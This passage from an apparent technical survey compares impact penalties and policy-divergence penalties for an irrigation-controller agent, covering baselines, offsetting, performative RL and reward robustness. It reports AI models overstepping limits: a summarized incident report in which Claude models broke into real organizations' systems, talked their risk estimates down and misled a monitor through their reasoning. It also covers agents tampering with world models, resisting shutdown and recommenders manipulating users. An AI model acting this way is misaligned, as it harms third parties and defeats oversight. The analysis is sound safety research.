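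An agent scored on predicted impact also has an incentive to adopt a world model that predicts less impact. Naiff and Goel think this incentive is stronger than the one to tamper with a reward signal, because a changed world model can also help the agent achieve goals in the real world. Training the model only on prediction accuracy, and not on the penalized score, should weaken the incentive. In 2023, Naiff and Goel found little research on how impact measures respond to better models or to tampering.

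### Broader goals, later measurements and richer models

One reply to the circularity is to use many auxiliary goals. In Overman and Bayati's summary of the reasoning behind AUP, an action with large effects on many auxiliary objectives probably has a large effect on the true objective too. A flooded road might keep a mechanic from the pump or delay a fertilizer delivery, so it would affect some of the goals.

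Adding more goals helps if the goals are too narrow, but not if the modeled state is too narrow to distinguish a dry road from a flooded one. In that case, the controller computes the same return from both roads for every possible goal, so the difference is zero however many goals are used.

Values learned directly from experience can do better, depending on the learning method. For example, suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for each step with dry soil. After a flood the soil never dries, so the true return for opening the gate from a dry field is 1. A learner that adds up the rewards recorded after each gate opening would learn this, even without a variable for the road. Q-learning would not, because it adds the current reward to the discounted value of the next state. That state is "moist field", and the moist fields in the log nearly always dry out, so Q-learning estimates a return of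 about 9.1, the same as for opening the valve.

Another reply is to measure effects after they happen. People can see that the road is under water, whatever the controller's model predicted. Overman and Bayati's method uses such observations by raising the penalty weight during deployment in response to observed losses. But if the penalty can't distinguish the gate from the valve, a higher weight discourages the use of both, and the controller may eventually have to fall back on the baseline action all the time.

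More specific feedback may avoid this. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that grant each other favors, some of which harm an absent team. A penalty on harmful favors cut the rate of harm among trap favors from 43.9% to 24.1%. Agents also granted fewer favors overall (70.5%, down from 77.5%), so part of the improvement came from helping less. The paper then tested automatic checks that reported errors after the fact. One listed the files edited in the last round, and the other identified the code that had broken the tests. The results suggest that such feedback can help agents keep granting favors while choosing safer ways to carry them out.

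Feedback suits software better than sluice gates because people can often repair broken code, though undoing an agent's effects still takes some work. *Planarian* (2026), which describes a system for managing the state of an agent's environment, explains that recovery must cover both the local machine and remote systems, and keep them consistent with each other and with the agent's context. Restoring the irrigation controller's memory to this morning's copy would leave the road flooded and the controller unaware of it. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that human feedback is expensive to collect and may be biased or late.

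The remaining reply is to add more detail to the model. Adding the road to the state solves the problem of the gate, and Armstrong and Levinstein's huge list of coarse variables applies the same idea to the whole world. But Lindner and colleagues argue that detail causes a new problem in chaotic environments, where a small disturbance eventually changes almost everything. An agent with an accurate model would predict a large impact for every action, and better predictions would make the problem worse. With a high $\lambda$ the agent would do nothing, and with a low one the penalty would allow serious harm along with the harmless changes.

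Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of single courses of events, an idea that goes back to Armstrong and Levinstein. Suppose evaporation from a watered field influences which of 1,000 equally likely weather patterns arrives next month. If we simulate one future with the watering and one without, their weather will differ with probability 0.999. But the two probability distributions are identical, because every pattern still has a probability of 0.001. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that used this idea. It would deal with chaos that the model represents, but not with a variable the model lacks.

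People can sometimes protect what the model omits by changing the environment. The farmer could padlock the gate. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this *environment shaping*, and it works even if the agent has no information about the side effect. It requires somebody who has noticed the danger and can alter the environment, and it is unsuitable if the agent's model and policy change often.

### Predicting the baseline

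An impact penalty also requires predicting what would have happened otherwise. If the baseline is inaction, that prediction may be less reliable than the prediction of what the controller will do.

Suppose the operators leave the valve closed on 70% of steps, independently of everything else. The probability of ten closed steps in a row is then 2.8%, and the probability of a hundred in a row is about $3\times10^{-16}$. With the inaction baseline, the penalty late in the day compares the field with one that nobody has watered for nearly a hundred steps. In practice, no log of these operators will contain such a field. Its soil may have cracked and its crop died, and a model fitted to well-tended fields was fitted without data on either.

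The stepwise baseline is better in this respect because it departs from the current state by only one idle step, but its rollouts then continue with more idle steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, steps from the eleventh onward carry 35% of the weight ($0.9^{10}$), so a substantial part of the penalty depends on long idle periods that are rare in the log.

Inaction can also be dangerous, as on the winding road. Starting the baseline earlier doesn't necessarily help, since an AI may take over a car that is already moving. Lindner and colleagues consider it an open problem to find safe baselines for tasks that require continuous control. Experts could design a safe policy by hand, but this takes time and isn't always feasible.

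The rollout after the agent's own action has a related problem. If the agent takes no further actions in the rollout, the prediction covers only the first step of any longer plan. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps but can't prepare to land. They suggest letting the agent follow its current policy in the rollout instead. That would be more realistic, but a new policy's later steps may also be outside the data.

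For the irrigation controller, the operators' policy is still the natural baseline. It also corrects one of the mismatches in the table. At the second farm, the operators would have flooded the road anyway on 95% of days, so the expected impact of opening the gate drops from 0.63 to about 0.03. This baseline doesn't correct the mismatch at the 40% setting, whose predicted effect is small whichever baseline we use.

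This is close to Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, in which nobody switches the controller on and the operators keep watering the field. Under the later inaction baselines, the controller is present but idle, and nobody waters the field.

### Undoing the task and resisting change

Interference and offsetting can both push an agent away from the data. An agent that prevents the harvest leaves an overripe crop in the field, a situation no operator ever managed. An agent that floods the road to offset having rescued it ends up in the states that the log covers worst.

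But offsetting can also bring an agent back to familiar conditions. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent pays for the broken vase at the moment it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Closing it earns nothing. (With AUP, which charges for gains as well as losses, closing the door may even cost something.)

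They therefore want a new baseline that lets an agent reverse the steps it took toward the task but not the results of the task. If the task has a clear goal state and the designer has a causal diagram of the environment, the results the agent would have to leave in place are whatever follows from the goal in the diagram. Irrigation has no goal state because the controller earns reward at every step, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to handle such tasks.

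An earlier proposal was to allow all offsetting and keep rewarding the agent as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to outweigh real side effects. The continuing reward also gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off, since it would then stop receiving that reward.

Progress since 2021 has been uneven. The penalty on final impact in *All's Well That Ends Well* doesn't distinguish between closing the door and undoing the task. As a compromise, Naiff and Goel suggest that the agent compare whole plans over a short window with doing nothing over the same window. The agent could then close the door within the window, but it would have no reason to reverse changes from long ago, which other people may now rely on. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*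 (2025) still uses the stepwise inaction baseline, for the reasons Krakovna and colleagues gave. Overman and Bayati have made the most progress on choosing $\lambda$, but their guarantee assumes a safe baseline.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also use the world without the agent as a baseline, but to judge performance rather than to penalize impact. They compare values instead of states, so an agent is harmful if the outcome is worse by human preferences than it would have been without the agent. To distinguish a catastrophe from a lesser harm, such as a broken vase, they add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. If the farm is worth 8 without the agent and 0 under such a course of events, an agent that leaves it worth 2 has destroyed three-quarters of the difference. A successful harvest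 counts as a benefit on this scale, not as a deviation. But the calculation requires the true reward, which the irrigation controller doesn't have.

### Models that treated real systems as a simulation

In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

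In this report's terms, the model condition failed. An action that would have affected nobody in a simulation affected a real organization. Two of the models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, mostly described the systems they reached as simulated. The incidents provide unusually detailed evidence about the beliefs an agent would have had to use to compute either penalty, though they tested neither.

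If an impact penalty counts only changes to the real world, its expected value is the probability that the target is real multiplied by the impact if it is. In a replay of the Mythos 5 incident, a researcher asked the model for that probability, and it answered 5%. When the researcher asked why it was going ahead despite the risk, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less. With an impact of 0.63 for a real target, the expected penalty would have fallen from 0.03 to about 0.01 without any new evidence. Naiff and Goel's incentive would push an agent's estimate in the same direction. Here the bias arose without a penalty, and Anthropic suspects that the momentum of the task contributed to it.

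If the penalty had also counted changes to simulated systems, it would have penalized the intrusions, but also every successful exercise, since the assignment was to break into a target. A penalty weight low enough to allow the exercises would probably have allowed the intrusions too.

Anthropic replayed the internal research model's transcript from the point where the model had originally recognized a real company and stopped. With the transcript unchanged, the model backed off within ten turns in 5.5% of replays. It backed off in every replay when researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the environment was real, and in none when the sentence said that the environment was simulated. An impact penalty based on the same belief would have been large with the "real" sentence and close to zero with the "simulated" one.

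Mythos 5, by contrast, acted outside the exercise just as often when it had stronger evidence that the internet was real. At one decision point, that evidence raised the share of replays in which it said the internet was real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays. An impact penalty might have helped here, because it would have penalized actions that could affect real systems, a possibility the model acknowledged and then disregarded. When told unambiguously that the system was real, Mythos 5 did abandon its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

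A policy-divergence penalty would have needed a reference policy that behaved differently in the same context, though not an estimate of impact. Anthropic's replays give a rough idea of how much the choice of reference policy matters. At the step where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it went ahead in about 77% of single-turn replays, so an agent that always goes ahead diverges from it by only 0.26 nats at that step. The newer Claude Mythos 5.1 went ahead in about 15% of replays, which gives 1.9 nats. Claude Opus 5 never did, so the penalty would have been very large. But on the research model's transcript, Opus 5 nearly always went ahead, and the penalty would have been almost zero. A reference policy that accepts the false premise treats the attack as normal behavior for an exercise.

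Other results suggest that an impact estimate is more useful when it doesn't depend on the agent's own account. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each action on its own, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled about 1% that way. For the research model's main deliberation about whether the internet was real, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31%. The models had the necessary knowledge, but the context had biased how they used it.

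The same bias can spread to a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution, though. In the research model's case, the monitor found nothing when given only the actions and their results. It would have flagged the incident only because the model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it. A different classifier would have blocked only 7% of the research model's actions, possibly because they closely resembled a regular exercise, and a policy-divergence penalty might have missed them for the same reason.

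Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An impact penalty could have counted the changes Claude made to real data, because Claude was right about what it was changing. In replays, further evidence that the company was real did not change its behavior. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate of action against the company from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

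## What happens when the environment reacts to the policy

The bounds so far assume that the controller's policy doesn't change the true transition kernel, which the controller may not know. This assumption is often false on a shared canal. If the controller takes more water than the operators did, farmers downstream may pump harder. The canal level then drops, and the same valve setting delivers less water than it did in the logged data.

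*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) formalizes this problem. Deploying a policy $\pi$ produces an environment $M_\pi$ with its own transition kernel $P_\pi$ and reward function $r_\pi$. The paper's examples are recommender systems, which change how people use a platform, and self-driving cars, which change how pedestrians behave. It builds on *Performative Prediction* (2020), which studies predictions that change the data they are meant to predict.

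A policy is *performatively optimal* if it earns the highest return in the environment it produces, so it maximizes $V_\pi(M_\pi)$. It is *performatively stable* if no other policy would do better in that same environment:

$$V_\pi(M_\pi) \ge V_{\pi'}(M_\pi) \quad \text{for every } \pi'.$$

The owner of a stable policy has no reason to retrain it on the data it generates. But stable policies can be worse than optimal ones. In a one-state example from Mandal and colleagues, a policy chooses action A with probability $\theta$ and action B otherwise. A gives a reward of $0.5 - 0.2\theta$, and B gives $0.5 + 0.2\theta$. Always choosing B is stable and gives an average reward of 0.5 per step. Choosing A a quarter of the time raises the average to 0.525, but this policy isn't stable, because B gives 0.55 in the environment it produces and A gives only 0.45.

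### How far the controller can move

A robust guarantee requires something other than stability. The kernel that the new policy produces has to lie in the uncertainty set that the designer built around the old kernel. Mandal and colleagues make an assumption that helps here, called *sensitivity*: the environment changes by at most a constant times the change in occupancy. They use Euclidean distances. In the L1 distances used so far, with $\pi_0$ for the operators' policy, the assumption about the kernel becomes

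$$\max_{s,a}\left\|P_\pi(\cdot \mid s,a) - P_{\pi_0}(\cdot \mid s,a)\right\|_1 \le L\,\left\|\mu_\pi - \mu_{\pi_0}\right\|_1.$$

Suppose the uncertainty set has a radius of 0.1 around the operators' kernel and the sensitivity $L$ is 0.5. The new kernel then stays in the set as long as the occupancy changes by at most $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, so the controller can move up to 10% of its discounted time to different state-action pairs. Any error in the estimated kernel uses up part of the radius. If the estimate is off by 0.04, the limit on the occupancy change falls to 0.12.

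Staying close to the policy behind the data therefore protects the model condition as well as the coverage condition. The designer doesn't need a model of the farmers, only a limit on how strongly they react. *Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024) uses the same idea for prediction, where data from one deployed decision are a good guide to nearby decisions. If the designer refits the model after each deployment, the limit of 0.2 is measured from the latest deployed policy, as in a trust region.

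The limit protects only the model condition. The controller that opens the gate with probability 0.01 per step passes because it would change the occupancy by 0.18 if the farmers didn't react. The limit can also be far too strict. A controller that always uses the untried 40% valve setting changes the occupancy by 2, the maximum, even if it takes exactly as much water as the operators did and the farmers notice no difference.

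The remaining weakness is that the occupancy $\mu_\pi$ depends on the new kernel, which the designer doesn't know before deployment. Let $p$ be the occupancy change that the old kernel predicts and $x$ the actual change. The bound on how far a kernel error can shift a policy's occupancy gives

$$x \le p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,L\,x.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.5, this becomes $x \le p + 4.5x$, which puts no limit on $x$. The farmers' reaction changes where the controller goes, which may change their reaction again. If the sensitivity were 0.1, the actual change would be at most ten times the predicted one. At a sensitivity of 0.5, a prediction from the log wouldn't guarantee that the occupancy change stays below 0.2, so the designer would have to measure it after deployment.

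*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) avoids this difficulty by stating sensitivity in terms of the distance between policies. A limit on action probabilities is then enough, and the designer can check that limit in advance. However, this requires a stronger assumption. The farmers react to the water that reaches them, and small differences in action probabilities can add up to large differences in water, so the sensitivity constant may have to be much larger.

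### Neighbors who react all at once

People often react to a threshold. Suppose the operators open the valve on 30% of steps, and the farmers downstream tolerate this. If anyone opens it for more than 35% of the discounted time, the farmers switch on diesel pumps. Once the pumps are running, an open valve makes the field moist with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9, an L1 change of 0.8.

If we count only whether the valve is open, a controller that opens it 36% of the time changes the occupancy by 0.12. This is within the limit of 0.2, but the kernel moves eight times as far as the radius allows. No other value of $L$ would make the assumption true. Policies that open the valve 34.99% and 35.01% of the time differ by 0.0004 in occupancy and by 0.8 in their kernels. That requires a sensitivity of at least 2,000, and a closer pair would require more.

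Staying close to the operators' behavior still helps if they are some distance below the threshold. Here, no controller that keeps the valve open less than 35% of the time will trigger the pumps. But the threshold can't be located from a log of operators who never crossed it. If they kept the valve open 34.9% of the time, even a small increase could trigger the reaction.

Such jumps are common. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff receive extra help. The actual graduation rate jumps at the cutoff. Doctors who treat every patient above a certain predicted risk create the same kind of jump.

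Thresholds can also prevent stability. In an example that Farina and Perdomo repeat from earlier work, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most one half and 0 otherwise, and the loss is the squared error. No single prediction is stable, and repeated retraining makes the model alternate between predicting 0 and 1 forever.

Randomizing solves this. Suppose the developer deploys the predictions 0.5 and 0.501 equally often. Half of the outcomes are then 1 and half are 0. The average loss is 0.2505, and the best fixed prediction for these data has a loss of 0.25, so retraining would barely reduce the loss. Farina and Perdomo prove more generally that picking at random among the models produced by any learning algorithm whose average regret goes to zero is approximately stable, however people react.

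Each of those models has to be deployed, though, which is slow if a deployment lasts a season. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduced the number of deployments to roughly $d\ln(1/\epsilon)$ for a model with $d$ parameters and a stability gap of $\epsilon$, assuming a convex loss. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, reaching a gap of 0.01 with ten parameters takes about 46 deployments, compared with about 10,000 at the earlier method's general rate.

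### Stability in sequential problems

For reinforcement learning, the original route to stability was to retrain repeatedly with an extra term in the objective. Mandal and colleagues subtract $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|d\|_2^2$, where $d$ is the occupancy before normalization. This term doesn't measure distance from any reference policy. It discourages the agent from concentrating on a few state-action pairs, so that each new policy responds more smoothly to the latest environment. They prove that retraining converges if

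$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\epsilon_r + 5S\epsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, and $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_p$ are the sensitivities of the reward and the kernel. With three states, a discount factor of 0.9, a fixed reward and $\epsilon_p = 0.5$, the weight has to exceed 4.7 million. A term that strong would make the rewards irrelevant.

In practice, a much smaller weight can be enough. Mandal and colleagues tested a gridworld in which other agents could override the learner's moves. With a weight of 1, retraining converged when those agents responded smoothly to the learner's policy, but not when their response was almost abrupt.

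Mandal returned to the problem in 2026 and studied how much of the sensitivity assumption is necessary if the agent can pick at random from a mixture of policies. The answer depends on the kind of stability. A mixture is *globally stable* if no single alternative policy, followed from start to finish, would earn more reward on average in the environments that the mixture produces. *Local stability* is weaker because it counts the benefit of choosing better actions in the states that the deployed policies visit, but not the benefit of reaching other states. A single policy is locally stable if no small change to it appears to increase reward.

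Mandal proves that local stability requires no assumption about the environment at all, even if the environment jumps at thresholds. After each deployment, the algorithm raises the probability of actions that did well, by more in states that the policy visited often. A random pick from the first $T$ policies then has a local stability gap of at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{S\ln A}{2T}},$$

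where $A$ is the number of actions. With three states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.9, a gap of 1 out of a possible 10 takes about 16,500 deployments. No farm has that many seasons.

Global stability is sometimes impossible, even for mixtures. In an irrigation version of Mandal's counterexample, the controller draws water from the north or the south canal on each of ten days, and the farmers drain whichever canal it relies on more. Each time the controller draws from the drained canal, the crop dies with probability 0.2, while drawing from the other canal is safe. If the crop survives all ten days, the controller receives a reward of 1 at every later step.

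A mixture could combine two policies that choose between the canals almost evenly, one leaning very slightly north and the other very slightly south. The crop survives with probability $0.9^{10} = 0.35$ under each policy. Choosing north more often on any one day helps if the farmers have drained the south canal and hurts equally if they have drained the north canal, so the mixture is almost exactly locally stable.

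But a policy that always chose north would keep the crop alive with certainty in one of these environments and with probability $0.8^{10} = 0.11$ in the other, an average of 0.55. The gains from ten safe choices compound, so they outweigh the losses. Always choosing north therefore looks better by 0.71 in return, but only while the farmers are reacting to the old mixture. If the controller switched to it, the farmers would drain the north canal and the crop would survive 11% of the time. Mandal proves that every mixture has this problem to some extent. With these numbers, the global gap is always at least 0.22.

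Global stability becomes approximately achievable if the kernels have a *bounded transition range*. This means that every kernel that any policy can produce lies within an L1 distance $\epsilon_P$ of one reference kernel, however abruptly the environment jumps between them. Mandal's algorithm then reaches a global gap of at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

plus a term that shrinks with more deployments. At a discount factor of 0.9 this error floor is $900\,\epsilon_P$. A range of 0.1 gives 90 out of a possible 10, which guarantees nothing, and the range has to be below about 0.001 to guarantee a gap of 1.

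Some gap is unavoidable, but it may be far smaller than the maximum. A longer version of the canal example, with 19 days and a range of 0.1, has a gap of at least 0.076 even with unlimited data. Mandal also proves a lower bound of $\gamma\epsilon_P/(8(1-\gamma))$, or 0.11 here, for agents that learn only from a small number of their own episodes. For a range of 0.1, the unavoidable gap could lie almost anywhere between these figures and the maximum.

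The bounded range matters more than the stability result for comparing the penalties. If every possible kernel lies within 0.1 of the fitted one, an uncertainty set of radius 0.1 contains the true kernel whatever policy the controller deploys, so the model condition holds without any penalty. The farmers' pumps would require a radius of 0.8. By Lobel and Parr's formula, the return in a set of that size can be 7.8 lower than an estimate of 10.

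Stability is also no evidence that a policy is good. A controller that floods the road may be stable if the flood keeps the moisture sensors at their target, because retraining on the measured reward would produce the same policy.

### Uncertainty sets that move with the policy

A designer could let the uncertainty set change with the policy instead of keeping the policy close to a fixed set. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, do this for one-step predictions. The designer supplies a model of how the data will react to each possible decision, and the uncertainty set contains every reaction within a fixed KL divergence of the one the model predicts. If the true reaction is in the set, the worst-case loss over the set is an upper bound on the true loss for every decision.

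In one of their examples, the loss is $\theta z$, where $\theta$ is the decision and $z$ is a normally distributed outcome with variance $\sigma^2$ and a mean that depends on $\theta$. Guarding against every reaction within a KL divergence of $\rho$ adds exactly $\sqrt{2\rho\sigma^2}\,|\theta|$ to the expected loss. Robustness to an uncertain reaction thus acts as a penalty on the size of the decision. If $\theta = 0$ means leaving things as they are, this penalty closely resembles an impact penalty, although it comes from doubt about the model rather than concern about side effects.

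For the irrigation controller, such a set could include the farmers' threshold. But if the designer expects the pumps to start at 40% and they actually start at 35%, the true kernel is 0.8 away from the prediction for policies between those figures. A set with a radius of 0.1 then excludes the true kernel, just as the fixed set did.

Other work also lets the set depend on the decision. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) defines robust versions of optimality and stability for such sets. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) centers the set on the data each deployed decision produced, then retrains, so the designer doesn't have to predict the reaction.

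Work on sequential problems doesn't seem to offer a worst-case guarantee for an agent whose whole policy changes the transition kernel. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Enhancing Power System Resilience during Wildfires* (2026) comes close. Its uncertainty set changes when the operator switches a power line, because switching alters the flow through other lines and so their risk of failure. But the set depends on the state and the operator's current action, as in an ordinary robust MDP, and not on the whole policy. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies policies that change their environment, but there "robust" means robust to corrupted data.

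### Learners that gain by shifting their own data

In these models the environment's reaction is a nuisance for the learner, but a learner can also exploit it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their scores by changing the data they receive. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks better by learning about its users or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

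"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" describes two small tests in which a learner should ignore the chance to improve its later results by changing its environment. In the prediction test, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with mean zero. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for one of them adds about 0.25 to its current expected squared error but makes the other number perfectly predictable at the next step. In the reinforcement learning test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns it 0.5 more now but lowers its reward at the next step by 1. The agent should defect because its discount factor is zero.

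Ordinary training passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. The learners often sacrificed current performance to improve their future data, especially in large populations. No individual learner had an incentive to do this, but those that happened to make their future data easier scored better, so the selection step copied them.

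Cooperation can also arise without selection. Q-learning without a population cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that mostly repeats its previous action usually cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. Cooperation can therefore look better even to an agent that considers only the current reward.

In a simulated news recommender, population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more and shifted the user base sooner. The extra shift appeared only in learners with an accuracy above 60%, so a weak learner might pass a safety test that a stronger version would fail. Some shift was unavoidable because showing an article in the simulation always increased interest in its topic.

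Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from a learner's changes goes to another learner. This brought the behavior close to normal in most versions of the small tests but didn't work well in the recommender.

These results suggest that including either penalty in each learner's objective may not be enough if an outer process selects learners by their unpenalized scores. A farm company that tries 20 controllers each season and copies the ones with the steadiest moisture readings could select for controllers that push the neighbors into a convenient pattern, even if no controller plans to. The selection step would have to include the penalty too.

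### Penalizing the reaction itself

An impact penalty could be based on the environment's reaction, measured as the difference between $P_\pi$ and the operators' kernel $P_{\pi_0}$, or as the extra pumping downstream. It would then permit the 40% setting if the farmers didn't react, and penalize a small increase in watering if it caused extra pumping. A policy-divergence penalty can't distinguish changes in watering by whether the farmers react to them.

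The penalties described earlier would need a different baseline to account for the environment's reaction. In performative reinforcement learning, the transition kernel $P_\pi$ depends on the whole deployed policy. With the stepwise inaction baseline, both branches of the comparison therefore use the same $P_\pi$, and the farmers' reaction cancels out. The baseline has to be the environment that another policy, such as the operators', would have produced.

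Carroll, Dragan and colleagues developed a penalty of this kind in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They trained a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. The objective rewarded recommendations that suited users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations, which served as a baseline for change without the recommender's influence.

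The table gives average total scores over 1,000 simulated users. The last recommender trained only on the learned user model, but all scores use the users' true preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
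| Long-term, penalty, learned user model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender moved users to a region where their choices were easy to predict. The penalty prevented most of this shift and reduced the current score by about 30%. The penalty worked almost as well with the learned user model, which is encouraging because a real designer would have only a learned model. But the simulation was designed to reward manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues had to assume how users choose between items.

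The learned model also underestimated the harm where it was greatest. It gave the unpenalized long-term recommender scores of 1.28 and 2.05 in the last two columns, instead of −0.08 and −1.09, though it still ranked the recommenders correctly. This error is a mild case of the circularity in impact estimates, since the model had to predict reactions to a policy unlike those in its data.

Measuring the reaction after deployment avoids that problem, but the controller may not have caused all of the measured change. Suppose pumping rises by 30% after the controller takes over, but a dry summer also raises it by 25% on a similar canal with no controller. Only about 5 percentage points of the increase are plausibly due to the controller. A penalty on all 30 would penalize the controller for the effect of the weather and give it an incentive to interfere with the neighbors' pumps.

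Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, show why attributing a change in the data to the model usually takes an experiment. Standard methods can detect the change but can't determine whether the model caused it. One common detector, which looks for rising errors, missed every model-caused change in their tests, because a self-fulfilling prediction can make errors fall. Their method temporarily replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern, reverses the pattern at regular intervals, and checks whether the data change with it.

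This method reliably detected strong feedback in simulations and raised false alarms in at most 20% of runs without feedback. It failed on a credit card dataset in which only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with known feedback to test it on. The test also has to be run before the system settles, because a stable policy no longer changes its data.

The irrigation equivalent would be to alternate between heavy and light watering and see whether downstream pumping changes in response. Both penalties would discourage this experiment, because it departs from the operators' policy and may disturb the neighbors. Chen and Huang's algorithm also relies on varying the policy. It compares the returns of slightly different policies, each in the environment it produces, which gives it information unavailable to an agent that never leaves its reference policy.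 Under smoothness conditions, the algorithm reaches the performatively optimal policy.

Experiments are safest if the reaction is reversible. In Mandal and colleagues' model, the kernel depends only on the current policy, so returning to the operators' policy would restore the old kernel. Returning to it would not restore the old kernel if the farmers had responded by drilling permanent wells. An impact penalty that measured irreversible changes downstream could discourage the controller from provoking that reaction, but computing the penalty would require predicting the wells before anyone drilled them.

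Neither penalty protects the model from changes that the agent didn't cause, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls exogenous. After the water company rebuilds the weir, a controller that behaves exactly like the operators still has zero policy divergence and zero impact relative to them.

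## Which guarantees follow from each penalty

A policy-divergence penalty does nothing about a rebuilt weir, but it protects against some errors in the reward, by an amount that an exact formula gives.

### A KL penalty as a worst case over rewards

Consider a single decision, with a reference policy $\pi_0$ and a new policy $\pi$. Let $\Delta(a)$ be the amount by which the measured reward for action $a$ exceeds the intended one. Suppose the designer knows only that these errors satisfy

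$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\tau} \le 1.$$

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that the largest expected loss such errors can cause is the KL penalty with weight $\tau$:

$$\max_{\Delta}\ \sum_a \pi(a)\Delta(a) = \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

To see why, we split the expected loss into two parts:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\Delta(a) = \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \tau\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\tau}}{\pi(a)}.$$

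An average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, so the last sum is at most $\ln\sum_a \pi_0(a)e^{\Delta(a)/\tau}$. The constraint keeps this quantity at or below zero. The loss reaches the limit when $\Delta(a)=\tau\ln(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$.

For example, let the reference probabilities be (0.5, 0.5), the new ones (0.9, 0.1), and $\tau=1$. The worst errors are $\ln 1.8 = 0.588$ for the first action and $\ln 0.2 = -1.609$ for the second. They satisfy the constraint because the average of 1.8 and 0.2 is 1. The expected loss is $0.9\times0.588-0.1\times1.609=0.368$, which equals the KL divergence.

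The inequality holds in every state, so we can add it up over an episode. For any reward errors in the set, the intended return is at least the measured return minus $\tau$ times the discounted sum of KL divergences.

In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) proved more generally that, for any convex penalty on occupancy, the best policy under the penalty is also optimal for the worst-case reward. Such penalties include KL penalties on actions. Suppose the measured rewards in the example are 2.2 and 0, so the best policy under the penalty is (0.9, 0.1). After we subtract the worst-case errors, both actions are worth 1.61, so no other policy could do better.

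Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, started with a set of reward errors and derived the penalty from it. If the errors in a state form a vector of length at most $\alpha$, the penalty is $\alpha\|\pi_s\|$, where $\|\pi_s\|$ is the length of the vector of action probabilities. That length is 0.91 for (0.9, 0.1) and 0.71 for (0.5, 0.5), so the penalty favors randomness rather than closeness to the operators. A designer who wants robustness to reward errors therefore doesn't always need a reference policy.

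### Whether the flood is one of those errors

The constraint allows the measured reward to be too high for one action only if it is too low for another. On a flooded road, the sensors overstate the reward by 1 for every action. This gives an average of $e^{1/\tau}$, which exceeds the constraint's limit of 1 at any weight.

We can get around this by assigning the whole loss, 9 points of discounted reward, to the action that causes the flood. The average is then $0.9999+0.0001\,e^{9/\tau}$. This is still above 1, so by the proof, $\tau$ times the logarithm of this average is added to the possible loss at each step while the gate is closed.

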